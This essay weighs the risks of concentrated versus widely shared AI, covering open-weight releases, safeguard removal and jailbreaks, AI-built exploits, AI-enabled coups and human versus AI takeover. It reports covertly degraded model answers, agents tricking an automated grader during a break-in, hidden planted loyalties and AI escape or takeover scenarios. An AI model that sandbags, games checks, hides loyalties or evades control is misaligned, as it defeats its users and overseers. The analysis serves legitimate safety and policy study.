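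In *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) relies more on history. He contrasts a "singleton", one supremely powerful AI built by whoever gets there first, with a plural world in which almost everyone has capable AI. He expects the plural world to have accidents and malicious users, as the printing press and the internet did. But he argues that concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, while runaway AI is still largely a thought experiment. He therefore puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict access.

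In an interview, *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), Naam says that having several competing companies with closed models is much less risky than having only one, and that open-weight models reduce the risk of monopoly further. He would like developers to use one another's AIs to check their own. He says he would reconsider if he believed that an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

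Naam describes two futures but leaves out the one MIRI wants, in which nobody builds a superintelligence. The history he cites is also stronger evidence against unchecked rulers than against limits on access. A commenter on his essay doubted that diversity is good in itself, and imagined a world with a "wonderful diversity of nuclear, biological, and chemical weapons".

The computer scientist Andy Konwinski (2026) takes a more moderate position in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. He accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons, and he does not want openness regardless of the consequences. But he objects that companies that control access to the best AI start to see themselves as its governors. He wants public and philanthropic money to fund a "research commons", where scientists could work with leading models without joining a private laboratory.

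### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

Konwinski's example is an Anthropic policy that lasted less than two days. On 9 June 2026 the company released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. The programmer Simon Willison quoted the key passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026). Anthropic had added measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" when somebody asked for help developing the most advanced language models, for example with the systems that train them.

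*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the limits would have given users deliberately worse answers without their knowledge. Fable's restrictions on hacking and biology, by contrast, openly sent users to a weaker model. Anthropic expected the covert limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. The critics included people who usually side with the company on safety. Howard objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging anyone else who tried.

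Anthropic gave way late the next evening, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) records the change under 11 June. The company's apps now send such requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Anthropic says it does not want to speed up rivals whose systems may be as risky as its own but have weaker safeguards.

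Anthropic gave up the secrecy but kept the restriction, so Konwinski's complaint still applies. Public pressure worked quickly, but only because the company had described the policy in writing. A less candid company might have weakened its model's answers for months before anyone could prove it. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers do not have this problem, because nobody else can change their copy.

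### Releases that nobody can take back

Once a company publishes an AI model's weights, nobody can withdraw the copies that others have downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a company running a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or take the model offline. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights. Before release, it can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

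Many people remove the safeguards from AI models. Stokel-Walker (2026) found in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 the Hugging Face platform hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that somebody had removed their safeguards. Some users of these models are not criminals and simply want a model that answers every question.

Sometimes users can bypass an open model's safeguards without removing them. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But AISI, which has no such interest, also found that safeguards on earlier open models barely interfered with its hacking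 tests.

People misuse closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude in attacks on about thirty organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. Some of the attacks succeeded, but Anthropic could see the activity on its own systems, so it banned the accounts and warned the victims. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe worries about criminals who run similar hacking agents privately, where no AI company can watch them.

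Closed models also have drawbacks for honest users. Fable 5's filters were at first so strict that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade.

Developers can at least estimate the danger before they release a model. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI did this in August 2025. The company trained its open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, because it assumed that somebody else would eventually try. The retrained model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the company's danger threshold for biology. The test is sensible because it doesn't rely on safeguards that users can remove. But each new model needs its own test, and a developer that gets a bad result has to be willing to keep the weights private.

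### One attacker among millions

Howard is right that most people would not use AI to hurt others. That may be enough to limit ordinary crime, because honest people and their AIs would greatly outnumber the criminals. But if a weapon could kill millions, the number of attackers matters more than their share of the population.

Suppose 100 million people have a model that could help them attempt a catastrophic attack, and one in ten million of them would do it. That makes ten attackers. If each has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is

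*1 − 0.99^10 = 0.096*

or about 10%. If only a thousand organisations had the model and were just as unlikely to attack, there would most likely be no attackers at all. These numbers are invented, but they show why a tiny fraction of malicious users can matter.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that almost inevitably destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, but Bostrom thinks this may be luck, because humanity has no way to put a ball back.

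Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear bombs are hard to make, but physics might have allowed people to build one at home from common materials. Cities could then hardly have survived, since some people would have used the bombs out of hatred, madness or greed. He hypothesises that continued technological progress will eventually make such devastation extremely likely unless the world gets much better at preventing crimes before they happen and at acting together. He does not claim to have proved this, and he recognises that surveillance strong enough to stop every attacker could also support a tyranny.

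Naam considers that danger decisive. He says that every technology has caused damage, and that the proposed remedies make totalitarianism more likely. But he says he would change his mind if a model could cause extinction by itself, whereas in Bostrom's example a person has to use the weapon. A purely obedient AI could be a black ball if it made mass killing easy enough.

Better defences could also lower the risk, and they don't require watching everyone. In the same calculation, cutting each attacker's chance of success from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total risk from about 10% to about 1%, roughly the same reduction as taking the model away from nine-tenths of its users. How feasible such defences are depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage in each field.

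### Finding and fixing software flaws

Software favours defenders in one important respect, because a programmer has to fix a flaw only once and copies of the fix can then reach every user over the internet. AI can also find flaws in large numbers. When Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public in April 2026, it gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues report that the defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

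But fixing a flaw can also reveal it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes fixes in its source code before it ships them to users, so attackers can study the changes and work out the flaw. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this. They told it to look for unshipped fixes, and after that it worked alone, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). It built working attacks on all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. Victims would only have to open a web page for an attacker to read files on their computers.

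The model took between 12 and 48 hours to develop each attack, according to the Russian report *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026). The researchers also spent around $100,000 trying the same thing on Google's Chrome, but failed.

A simple formula shows why the attacker's speed matters so much:

*days of exposure = days until users have the fix − days the attacker needs*

An Anthropic study of Firefox, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, found a median of 19 days between the publication of a fix and its release. An attacker who can turn the published fix into an exploit in two days has 17 days to use it, while one who needs a month is too late. If Mozilla shipped every fix within a week, the faster attacker would have at most five days. Mozilla has already moved its small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Firefox is a favourable case because it updates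 itself, whereas businesses often take weeks or months to fix their software.

So even if AI is equally good at attack and defence, it can help attackers more for a while, because somebody still has to test and install the fix. But the same experiment made Firefox safer, because the attacks relied partly on an unpublished flaw that Mozilla fixed in Firefox 159 after the researchers reported it. The researchers had used a model that anyone could download, so the fix is an example of how Howard and Naam expect wide access to help.

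It is harder to tell how much damage criminals have done with such models. In the autumn of 2026, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos had leaked in April. When he wrote this, GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible effect. A wave of reports of critical flaws in widely used software, called "Black October", followed soon afterwards. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, a hacker would still have to get people to visit the malicious page.

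A rise in reported flaws is ambiguous evidence, because defenders could be finding more of them before criminals do. The number of successful break-ins and the cost of the damage would be better measures.

### How long a head start lasts

Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start than Project Glasswing did. In August 2026 the company said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, while selected security partners used it in controlled settings, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then let anyone download the weights. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic have no plan to open their most capable hacking models to everyone and require organisations to register, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

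Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so defenders had about twenty weeks before an open model with comparable abilities appeared at the end of August. Z.ai's delay accounted for only two of those weeks. The rest came from the lag between open and closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates a slightly longer lag than AISI does.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes from this lag that restricting closed models is pointless. He thinks the security agencies of the United States and four close allies no longer believe that anyone can confine such abilities to well-meaning users. But a five-month restriction can still be useful if defenders spend the time fixing their worst flaws. It helps defenders without early access much less. Anthropic chose who took part in Glasswing, and a hospital or small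 software firm outside the scheme had to wait, then face attackers with similar tools. This is a good argument for Naam's claim that defenders need broad access, and it suggests that as many trustworthy defenders as possible should get a head start.

### Slower defences against disease

Five months would achieve far less in biology, because nobody can send a vaccine over the internet.

| Threat | What has to happen before people are safe | Typical or recent time |
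|---|---|---|
| Flaw in Firefox | Mozilla ships the fix and browsers update themselves | About 19 days after Mozilla publishes the fix |
| Flaw in business software | Each company tests and installs the fix | Weeks or months |
| New virus | Scientists develop and test a vaccine, factories make it, and nurses inject it | About 11 months from the genetic sequence to the first public Covid vaccinations |

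The Covid vaccines were by far the fastest ever developed, but most of the world waited much longer than 11 months for them. AI may shorten the design stage, but trials and manufacturing would still take time, and the virus would keep spreading in the meantime.

AI is already useful to experts in both defence and attack. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without certain safeguards, six biologists each had 16 hours to work with an AI specialist on a plan to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three biologists who did not specialise in plant disease produced better plans than all three who did. This is encouraging for defence, though six teams is a very small sample. The same help could also replace scarce expertise in a weapons programme. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 can significantly help well-resourced attackers but does not yet replace most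 world-class experts.

For this reason, the company blocks advanced biology requests in Fable 5 and plans to give vetted researchers access to Mythos 5. It concedes that a sophisticated, determined state would have a significant chance of getting the unprotected abilities anyway, for instance by stealing the weights. Howard's warning about theft therefore still holds, but a few states with the model are easier to deter than millions of anonymous users.

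Open models are less restricted. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that this model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, treats the first such attack as still to come, but reports that AI developers and government institutes now consider such an attack credible.

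Howard proposed guarding the equipment an attacker would need. If a benchtop DNA printer could help someone produce a dangerous germ, he thought securing those printers would be easier and less intrusive than restricting every computer. This would help especially against amateurs, who depend on commercial suppliers. But these safeguards will need regular updates as AI improves, and Anthropic already tests whether its models can design DNA that gets past suppliers' checks.

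Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, built a wider programme around this kind of defence in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants people to speed up technologies that make attacks harder and to be more cautious about the rest. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of new viruses, software mathematically proven to lack certain flaws, and tools that help people judge what they read.

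These defences don't require anyone to identify the attacker in advance. An air filter works equally well against a virus from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or a bat, and its owner doesn't have to trust a government with more power. However, a new model can spread around the world in a day, while fitting air filters in every school and office would take years and a lot of money. Some research, such as finding out what makes a virus spread, also helps attackers as well as defenders. In 2025 Buterin suggested that, besides building defences, the world should be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

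### The same model on unequal computers

Wide access to a model does not give everyone equal power, because people also need computers to run it. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which at one byte each take up 320 gigabytes of memory, about twenty times what an ordinary laptop has. Users can rent computers instead, and small jobs are cheap. When AISI tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, a long run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model.

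Richer users can run the same model for longer or run more copies of it. Suppose that an attempt to find a serious flaw costs $1,000 and succeeds 1% of the time. Someone who can pay for ten attempts has about a 10% chance of finding one, while a company that can pay for a thousand is almost certain to find one. If OpenAI can run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, a university with an equally good model and a thousandth of the computers can run only 20,000.

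This inequality sometimes helps defenders, since a large software company can outspend most criminals when it searches its own code. But it seriously weakens Howard's argument, because the AI companies he most wanted to restrain own the computers. Publishing the weights would let outsiders inspect and adapt a model, but most of the power gap would remain. Konwinski's research commons addresses this by buying computing power as well as opening up models, but he admits that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest laboratories.

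### Sharing every improvement

Michael Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, considers how access to AI could stay widespread once superintelligence arrives. He notes that whoever builds superintelligence first might not share it. His best answer is to move in small steps. Everyone gets an assistant that is clever but not superintelligent. The leading developer then makes an improvement too small to let it defeat all the existing AIs combined, gives that improvement to everyone, and repeats the process. A developer that kept an improvement for itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it could not win.

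How small the steps must be depends on who owns the computers. Let *s* be the developer's share of the world's computing power, and let *m* be how many times as effective its new AI is as everyone else's on the same computers. If power is simply computing multiplied by effectiveness, the rest of the world stays ahead as long as

*m × s < 1 − s*

which gives these limits:

| Developer's share of computing power | Improvement at which it matches everyone else |
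|---|---|
| 5% | 19 times |
| 10% | 9 times |
| 25% | 3 times |
| 40% | 1.5 times |
| 50% | None needed |

Software progress has recently doubled efficiency about every 4.5 months. At that pace, a developer with a quarter of the world's computers would reach its threefold limit after about seven months of secret work, if nobody else made progress. The table also assumes that everyone else unites. If only those with half of the remaining computing power did, the same developer's limit would fall to 1.5 times, which it could reach in under three months.

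Dickens gives the plan a 1–10% chance of working. He also doubts it would help if attack is easier than defence, because each person could then use a personal superintelligence to do catastrophic damage.

Even well-defended holders of powerful AI might harm one another. Dickens fears that superintelligent agents with different goals could fight wars, take revenge, or threaten others with terrible suffering to make them give in, and sometimes carry out the threat. More holders would mean more pairs that could come into conflict. If every pair had a one in a thousand chance of a disastrous conflict each year, independently of the others, the yearly risk would be about 0.3% with three holders, 4% with ten and 71% with fifty. But each of fifty holders would probably have less power than each of three, so their conflicts might do less damage. Deterrence has helped states avoid nuclear war so far,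 but only nine states have nuclear weapons.

Dickens would prefer to pause AI development, and he doubts that sharing AI safely would be any easier. Keeping each improvement small would require much the same measures as the halt that MIRI wants, including a binding international agreement, chip monitoring and a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who cheated.

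## Could central control of AI hand power to a few people?

Under central control, some people would have to monitor chips, decide which data centres to shut down and, if governments let a single AI project continue, run that project. AI could make these people harder to restrain, because rulers have always needed a great many people to cooperate with them and AI could end that need. Supporters of central control usually assume that others could restrain whoever held these powers, as courts, voters and officials restrain governments now.

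### Why rulers have needed so many people

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They wanted an elite KGB unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters formally controlled the army and the secret police, but that control was useless once their own men refused to act.

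Large plots are also hard to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about a planned coup has an independent 1% chance of giving it away. The probability that *n* people all stay silent is 0.99^*n*, which is about 90% for ten people, 5% for three hundred and less than 0.01% for a thousand. Real plotters get round this by telling most of their soldiers nothing until the last moment, but the coup can still fail if the soldiers refuse to obey once they see what is happening. A plotter with an army of obedient machines might need only ten people.

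Large projects depend on their workers' cooperation too. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. The leaders of such organisations have to convince their staff that the work is at least acceptable, but they would not have to convince AI workers.

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) argues that human limitations, such as a president's limited time, still constrained earlier expansions of American presidential power, and that AI removes them. The federal government has roughly two million civilian employees. A president who gave each of them one second of attention would need 23 days without sleep, so most officials inevitably act on their own understanding of the law. An AI system could read every memo they write and report anyone who departed from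 the president's wishes, or it could do their jobs itself.

Kulveit and colleagues expect institutions to stop needing people gradually, without anyone planning it. A leader who replaced soldiers and officials on purpose could bring about the same change much faster. Rose Hadshar told Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that existing checks and balances had developed for human speeds and abilities. She was not fatalistic about this, since people can draw on centuries of thinking about such checks.

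AI could also strengthen the public. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, describes an optimistic scenario in which citizens' AI agents check what politicians say against the evidence and against what they said before, which now takes time and expertise. This would help while politicians still needed votes, but would do much less against a ruler who no longer needed them. It also depends on the agents being honest. If a few companies or a government ran everybody's agents, the agents' advice might favour whoever had trained them.

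### How AI could help someone stage a coup

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) compare this danger with the more familiar one of AI takeover. In an AI-enabled coup, superhuman AI seizes power for a small group that controls it rather than for itself, but it needs much the same abilities as in a takeover. They mostly discuss coups in a single country, but they think that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country leading in AI.

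One of the three risk factors they identify is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. American soldiers swear an oath to the Constitution and must refuse plainly illegal orders, but a military AI has whatever loyalties its designers manage to train into it. A head of state could press those designers to make it put his orders above the law. Armed forces will probably be cautious about adopting weapons that need no human crew, but fear of a rival could make them hurry. Loyal AI in civilian agencies could also help a leader by watching opponents and finding pretexts to prosecute them.

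The American government and Anthropic have already fought over who sets the limits on military AI. The company wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, though a court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This argument has some merit, because a company that can make a military AI refuse orders might also be able to make it follow secret ones. But if a government accepts no limits from its supplier, the limits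 have to come from somewhere else, and a leader planning a coup would not want any.

Hidden loyalties are the second risk factor. Like a human spy, an AI could obey the law and pass its tests while secretly serving one person's interests. The head of an AI company would be well placed to arrange this, especially if AI had already replaced most of the employees who might notice. Each generation of AI could then train the same loyalty into the next, until some later models were running weapons or government offices. Anthropic's experiment with planted secret instructions suggests that the basic technique is feasible, though nobody has shown that such a loyalty would survive many generations of training. However, if an inspector relied on the company's existing AI to examine its next model, the existing AI might share the loyalty and conceal it.

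The last factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. A few executives or officials might have millions of AI strategists, weapons designers and hackers while everyone else had much weaker ones. They could take over other people's military robots by hacking them, or design new weapons without employing anyone who might warn the public. They might not have to defeat a whole army. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup, because the plotters persuaded the other forces not to intervene.

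80,000 Hours tells an invented story in which the American government, fearing China, merges all the country's AI development into one project in 2029. A council of officials and company executives runs the project. The leading company, Apex, gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032 those systems are subtly promoting Apex's interests, and less advanced models cannot detect it. When the president tries to block a merger, the council's economic models predict disaster, and he gives up. By 2035 the executives could seize power openly but have no need to. The story is deliberately stylised, but it illustrates a real weakness of central control, which is that a council with a balanced membership can still depend on whoever supplies its information.

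There are also reasons to doubt that coups of this kind will succeed. Mature democracies have almost never had coups, and control of one government is far from control of the world. Plotters who suspected that their AI was misaligned might also not dare to use it, since it could keep the power for itself. Progress in alignment would remove both this danger and the deterrent it creates.

### How likely is rule by a few?

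In November 2026, Forethought, the research group where Davidson and Hadshar work, published an attempt to quantify these dangers. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a roughly 23% chance that control of the future falls to a group of fewer than 25 people. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably carry out their controllers' intentions.

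More than half of this risk involves heads of government. The two most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and a democracy's leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes in which a company leader takes control without such a partner add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company would have to get past its own government, which can see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it.

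Because of its assumptions, 23% is not an estimate of the overall chance. Someone who gave superintelligence an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved if it did, would get

*0.8 × 0.5 × 0.23 = 0.092*

or about 9%. This leaves out any human takeover that happens with weaker AI or with AI that is only partly reliable.

The figures also rest heavily on judgement, because they combine the author's gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose an inconsistency, but it can also make small differences of opinion look large. Suppose a coup requires four steps to succeed. If each has a 50% chance, given that the earlier ones have succeeded, the coup succeeds about 6% of the time. At 60% each, it succeeds 13% of the time, and at 70%, 24%. No one could determine from the evidence available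 today which of these three is right. The author says the ranges are wide, and the ranking of the routes is probably more useful than the total.

If that ranking is right and governments are the likelier usurpers, moving AI out of private companies and into a government project would increase the danger. It would also weaken the check that keeps the companies' share down to 8%, because a government is less able to restrain an AI company after becoming its partner. However, a democratic project with everyone's computers and staff might be the best way to keep an autocracy from overtaking the democracies.

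### Should Western laboratories merge?

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AI with general human-level ability. Such a programme could centralise development by merging the leading American laboratories, perhaps with allied countries as partners, or it could compete with them.

The best argument for a merger is that it would give cautious developers time. Suppose four American companies are equally advanced and their nearest Chinese rival is four months behind, which is close to how the public models compared in May 2026. If one company stops for a month to investigate a worrying model, it falls behind three American competitors. A merged project could stop for almost four months and still be ahead. It could also give the same safety staff access to every model, so that warning signs did not stay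 inside one company.

A merger might also make theft less likely. If thieves have a 10% chance of stealing the parameters from each of four companies, and the attempts are independent, the chance that they succeed at least once is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. A single project would attract more spies, but even if they had a 20% chance of success, the risk would be lower than 34%. A government could also give the project better protection than most companies can afford. But a thief who did succeed would get the best model in the country.

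Neither benefit is guaranteed. The project's leaders might use their four months to build something more powerful, and China might see a merger as preparation for war and speed up in response. 80,000 Hours warns about this kind of effect. An actor that already held all the power might have less reason to cut corners on safety, but the stakes would rise while actors were still competing for that position, and the people involved might take greater risks to avoid losing.

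The main drawback of a merger is that nobody outside the project would have comparable AI. At present, a member of Congress who distrusts one company's model can consult another's. An engineer who resigns in protest can work for a competitor, and rival companies have the skill and the motive to expose one another's failures. In a single project, the people who controlled the most capable systems would also control most of the evidence about what those systems were doing. A merger would therefore deliberately create exclusive access, the third risk factor for a coup.

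Supporters can answer that no single person or institution has to control the project. A law could divide control among the president, Congress, the courts and allied governments, and require several of them to agree before anyone changed what the AI was loyal to. This resembles Madison's system of checks and balances. Each branch would probably also need its own access to the best AI and its own experts to inspect it. Congress could write these conditions into the law that created the project. Adding them later would be much harder, once the president's advisers had better AI than Congress.

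The case for a merger also depends on what would happen without one. If one company would pull far ahead, keeping the laboratories separate would not preserve a balance of power, and public control might be better than private. But a merger would destroy an existing balance if several laboratories would otherwise stay roughly level.

### A halt would leave nobody with a superintelligence

Supporters of a worldwide halt can reject both reckless competition and a monopoly, because no president or company can use a superintelligence to rule if nobody builds one. People who fear a human takeover therefore have almost as much reason to support a halt as people who fear an AI takeover. The ban that MIRI proposes would bind even a government that wanted to build one first.

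A halt to AI development would have to set its limit low enough to keep rulers dependent on the public's cooperation. AI well short of superintelligence could replace soldiers, censors and tax collectors, and that might be enough for a ruler to do without that cooperation. A halt aimed only at superintelligence could therefore come too late, while one that came early enough would have to stop systems with large and obvious benefits. A halt would also freeze the balance of power at the time. If one government already had much better AI than the rest and kept running it, the ban on new development would protect its lead.

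Enforcing a halt also requires strong powers. A government could use its authority over data centres against its opponents, or secretly exempt its own project, which would then face no competitors. An inspector who can switch off computers still needs people to carry out orders, and so is less dangerous than a ruler with a superintelligence. The bigger worry is that the government might become such a ruler through its secret project.

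### Would a human or an AI takeover be worse?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough note, Davidson argues that rule by a human might be worse than rule by a machine, though many people assume the opposite. He first argues that evolution often rewarded our ancestors for selfishness and cruelty, and that people still sometimes benefit from them, while developers can watch an AI throughout its training and reward it for being honest and kind. Davidson thought that the AIs of early 2025 were already nicer and more patient than most people, so he expects a typical future AI to have better values than a typical human.

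But neither a typical AI nor a typical person would take over the world, so the right comparison is between the AIs and people that would do so. This can reverse the result of comparing averages. Suppose that 90% of possible AIs score 8 on a scale of good values and 10% score −8, while 80% of people score 5 and 20% score −2. The average AI scores 6.4 and the average person 3.6. If only those with negative scores would ever seize power, an AI that seized power would score −8 and a person who did would score −2. The AI would be worse, despite the higher average, because the AIs' scores vary more.

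Davidson thinks this picture exaggerates the effect. Whether an agent seizes power depends largely on whether it respects laws and other people's freedom, and less on how good its final goals are. An AI with kind goals might take over because it thought it could run the world better. Its developers would then have given it decent values but failed to make it accept human control. In the example, if an AI's willingness to seize power were unrelated to its score, an AI that seized power would score 6.4 on average.

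He expects the selection to work in the other direction with humans. People who would seize the world for themselves are more likely than others to be narcissistic or callous. Some might be sadistic or vengeful, which an AI is less likely to be. He also expects a human ruler to make more catastrophic blunders than a very intelligent AI, though a ruler who listened to AI advice could avoid them. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

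His evidence that AIs would be kind is weaker than it may look. As he recognises, future models will do much more of their training on tasks marked by a computer, such as writing software, which reward success rather than kindness. Many of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to trick an automated grader, and few of them refused to help. A chatbot's good manners are a poor guide to what a system trained mostly to finish tasks would do with unlimited power, though the break-in does not show that such agents would rule badly.

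MIRI raises a more fundamental objection. It expects a superintelligence to end up with the wrong goals, in which case people would survive only if they happened not to be in its way. A human tyrant would probably want at least some other people to exist, if only as family, servants or admirers. Davidson answers that AIs are likely to share many human concepts and to care about things that people would recognise as good. An AI takeover would be worse than nearly any human one if MIRI is right, but if Davidson is right, the comparison depends largely on the usurper's character.

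A secure human ruler might also be milder than past dictators, because much repression is an attempt to hold on to power, and a ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have less reason to torture dissidents. 80,000 Hours mentions this argument but does not find it very persuasive. AI might produce so much wealth that a ruler could make everyone rich at almost no cost to himself. But rulers have often been cruellest to people who could do nothing to them. King Leopold II was a constitutional monarch in Belgium, but he ruled the Congo as his private property, and its people suffered forced labour and mass death. An all-powerful ruler might also choose an AI that flattered him over one that told him he was wrong.

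Even the worst dictatorships used to be limited in time, because dictators die and their successors often change course. An AI that ran the government could go on enforcing a dictator's wishes indefinitely. Nobody could strike or revolt effectively if machines did all the work and fighting, and a world government would have no foreign enemies. A human takeover might therefore be as permanent as an AI takeover.

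Concentrated power would be a loss even under a fairly good ruler. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* explains that it probably means fewer value systems among the people who shape the future. Diversity has drawbacks, but one benefit is "moral trade", in which people with different values each give way on what matters less to them. For example, someone who cares most about wilderness and someone who cares most about ending poverty could agree on a future they both liked. A single ruler would have nobody to bargain with, so the ruler's moral blind spots could become permanent policy.

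Some people think it matters little whether humans or AIs take over, and *New 80k problem profile* reports two of their arguments. The first is that most takeovers would involve both humans and AIs seeking power, so it would be hard to tell at the time which kind was under way. This is a good reason not to design safeguards against only one kind. The second is that most of the future's value might be lost in either case. This implies that both outcomes are about equally bad, which would make it simpler to choose between policies.

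### Weighing one risk against the other

An invented example shows how much depends on this comparison. Suppose that a single AI project would cut the chance of an AI takeover by 5 percentage points and raise the chance of a human takeover by 7. Let *A* be the harm that an AI takeover would do and *H* the harm that a human takeover would do. The project reduces the expected harm if

*0.07 × H < 0.05 × A*

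which means that *H/A* has to be less than 5/7, or about 0.71. So the project helps only if a human takeover is less than about 0.71 times as bad as an AI takeover. Other assumptions give very different limits:

| Fall in the chance of AI takeover | Rise in the chance of human takeover | The project helps if a human takeover is less than |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 points | 2.5 times as bad |
| 5 points | 7 points | 0.71 times as bad |
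| 5 points | 20 points | 0.25 times as bad |
| 1 point | 7 points | 0.14 times as bad |

In the second row, the chance of avoiding both takeovers falls by two points. The project lowers the risk of an AI takeover but raises the risk of a human takeover by slightly more, so it can be worthwhile only for people who think an AI takeover is clearly worse. Someone who agreed with Davidson would reject it. Someone who thought a human takeover was only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover would accept it, until the rise in the risk of human takeover reached 50 points.

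The two risks also affect each other. Most people would oppose a coup, so its leaders could not recruit many people to monitor their AI. They would have to trust it with weapons and follow plans they only partly understood. A misaligned AI could exploit this by helping ambitious people gain power and then pushing them aside. If a quarter of the extra human takeovers in the example ended this way, the chance of AI takeover would fall by only 3.25 points, the chance of lasting human rule would rise by 5.25, and the limit would drop from 0.71 to about 0.62.

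A successful human ruler might also stop other people from building dangerous AI, which would lower the risk of AI takeover. This would depend on whether the ruler was strong enough to end the international AI race or controlled only one country in it. Any estimate would have to include both effects, and nobody knows either well.

### Measures that reduce both risks

Some measures would obstruct both a misaligned AI and a human conspirator, so comparing the two risks matters less. An alignment audit, for example, searches a model for goals that its developers did not openly give it. The auditor can look for a hidden goal without first knowing whether it came from a training accident or from the company's chief executive.

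| Measure | How it hinders a misaligned AI | How it hinders human plotters |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment audits | They may reveal goals that arose by accident | They may reveal loyalties that somebody planted |
| Security for model weights | It is harder for an AI to copy itself out or tamper with its successor | It is harder for insiders or spies to steal a model or retrain it |
| Transparency about abilities and the use of computers | Outsiders can see when dangerous abilities appear | Outsiders can see whether a few people are keeping the best AI for themselves |
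| Clear rules for AI in government and the military | The AI has less freedom to act without permission | Leaders have less freedom to give AI illegal orders |

Whether these measures work depends on their details. An audit does little good if the auditor reports only to the person who might have planted the loyalty. Security rules can reduce theft but make exclusive access worse if they leave the best model in the hands of three executives. A sensible rule would require several people from different organisations to approve any change to a model's training, much as launching an American nuclear missile takes more than one officer. The missile rule stops a rogue officer but not a president, so the AI rule would also have to bind the people at the top.

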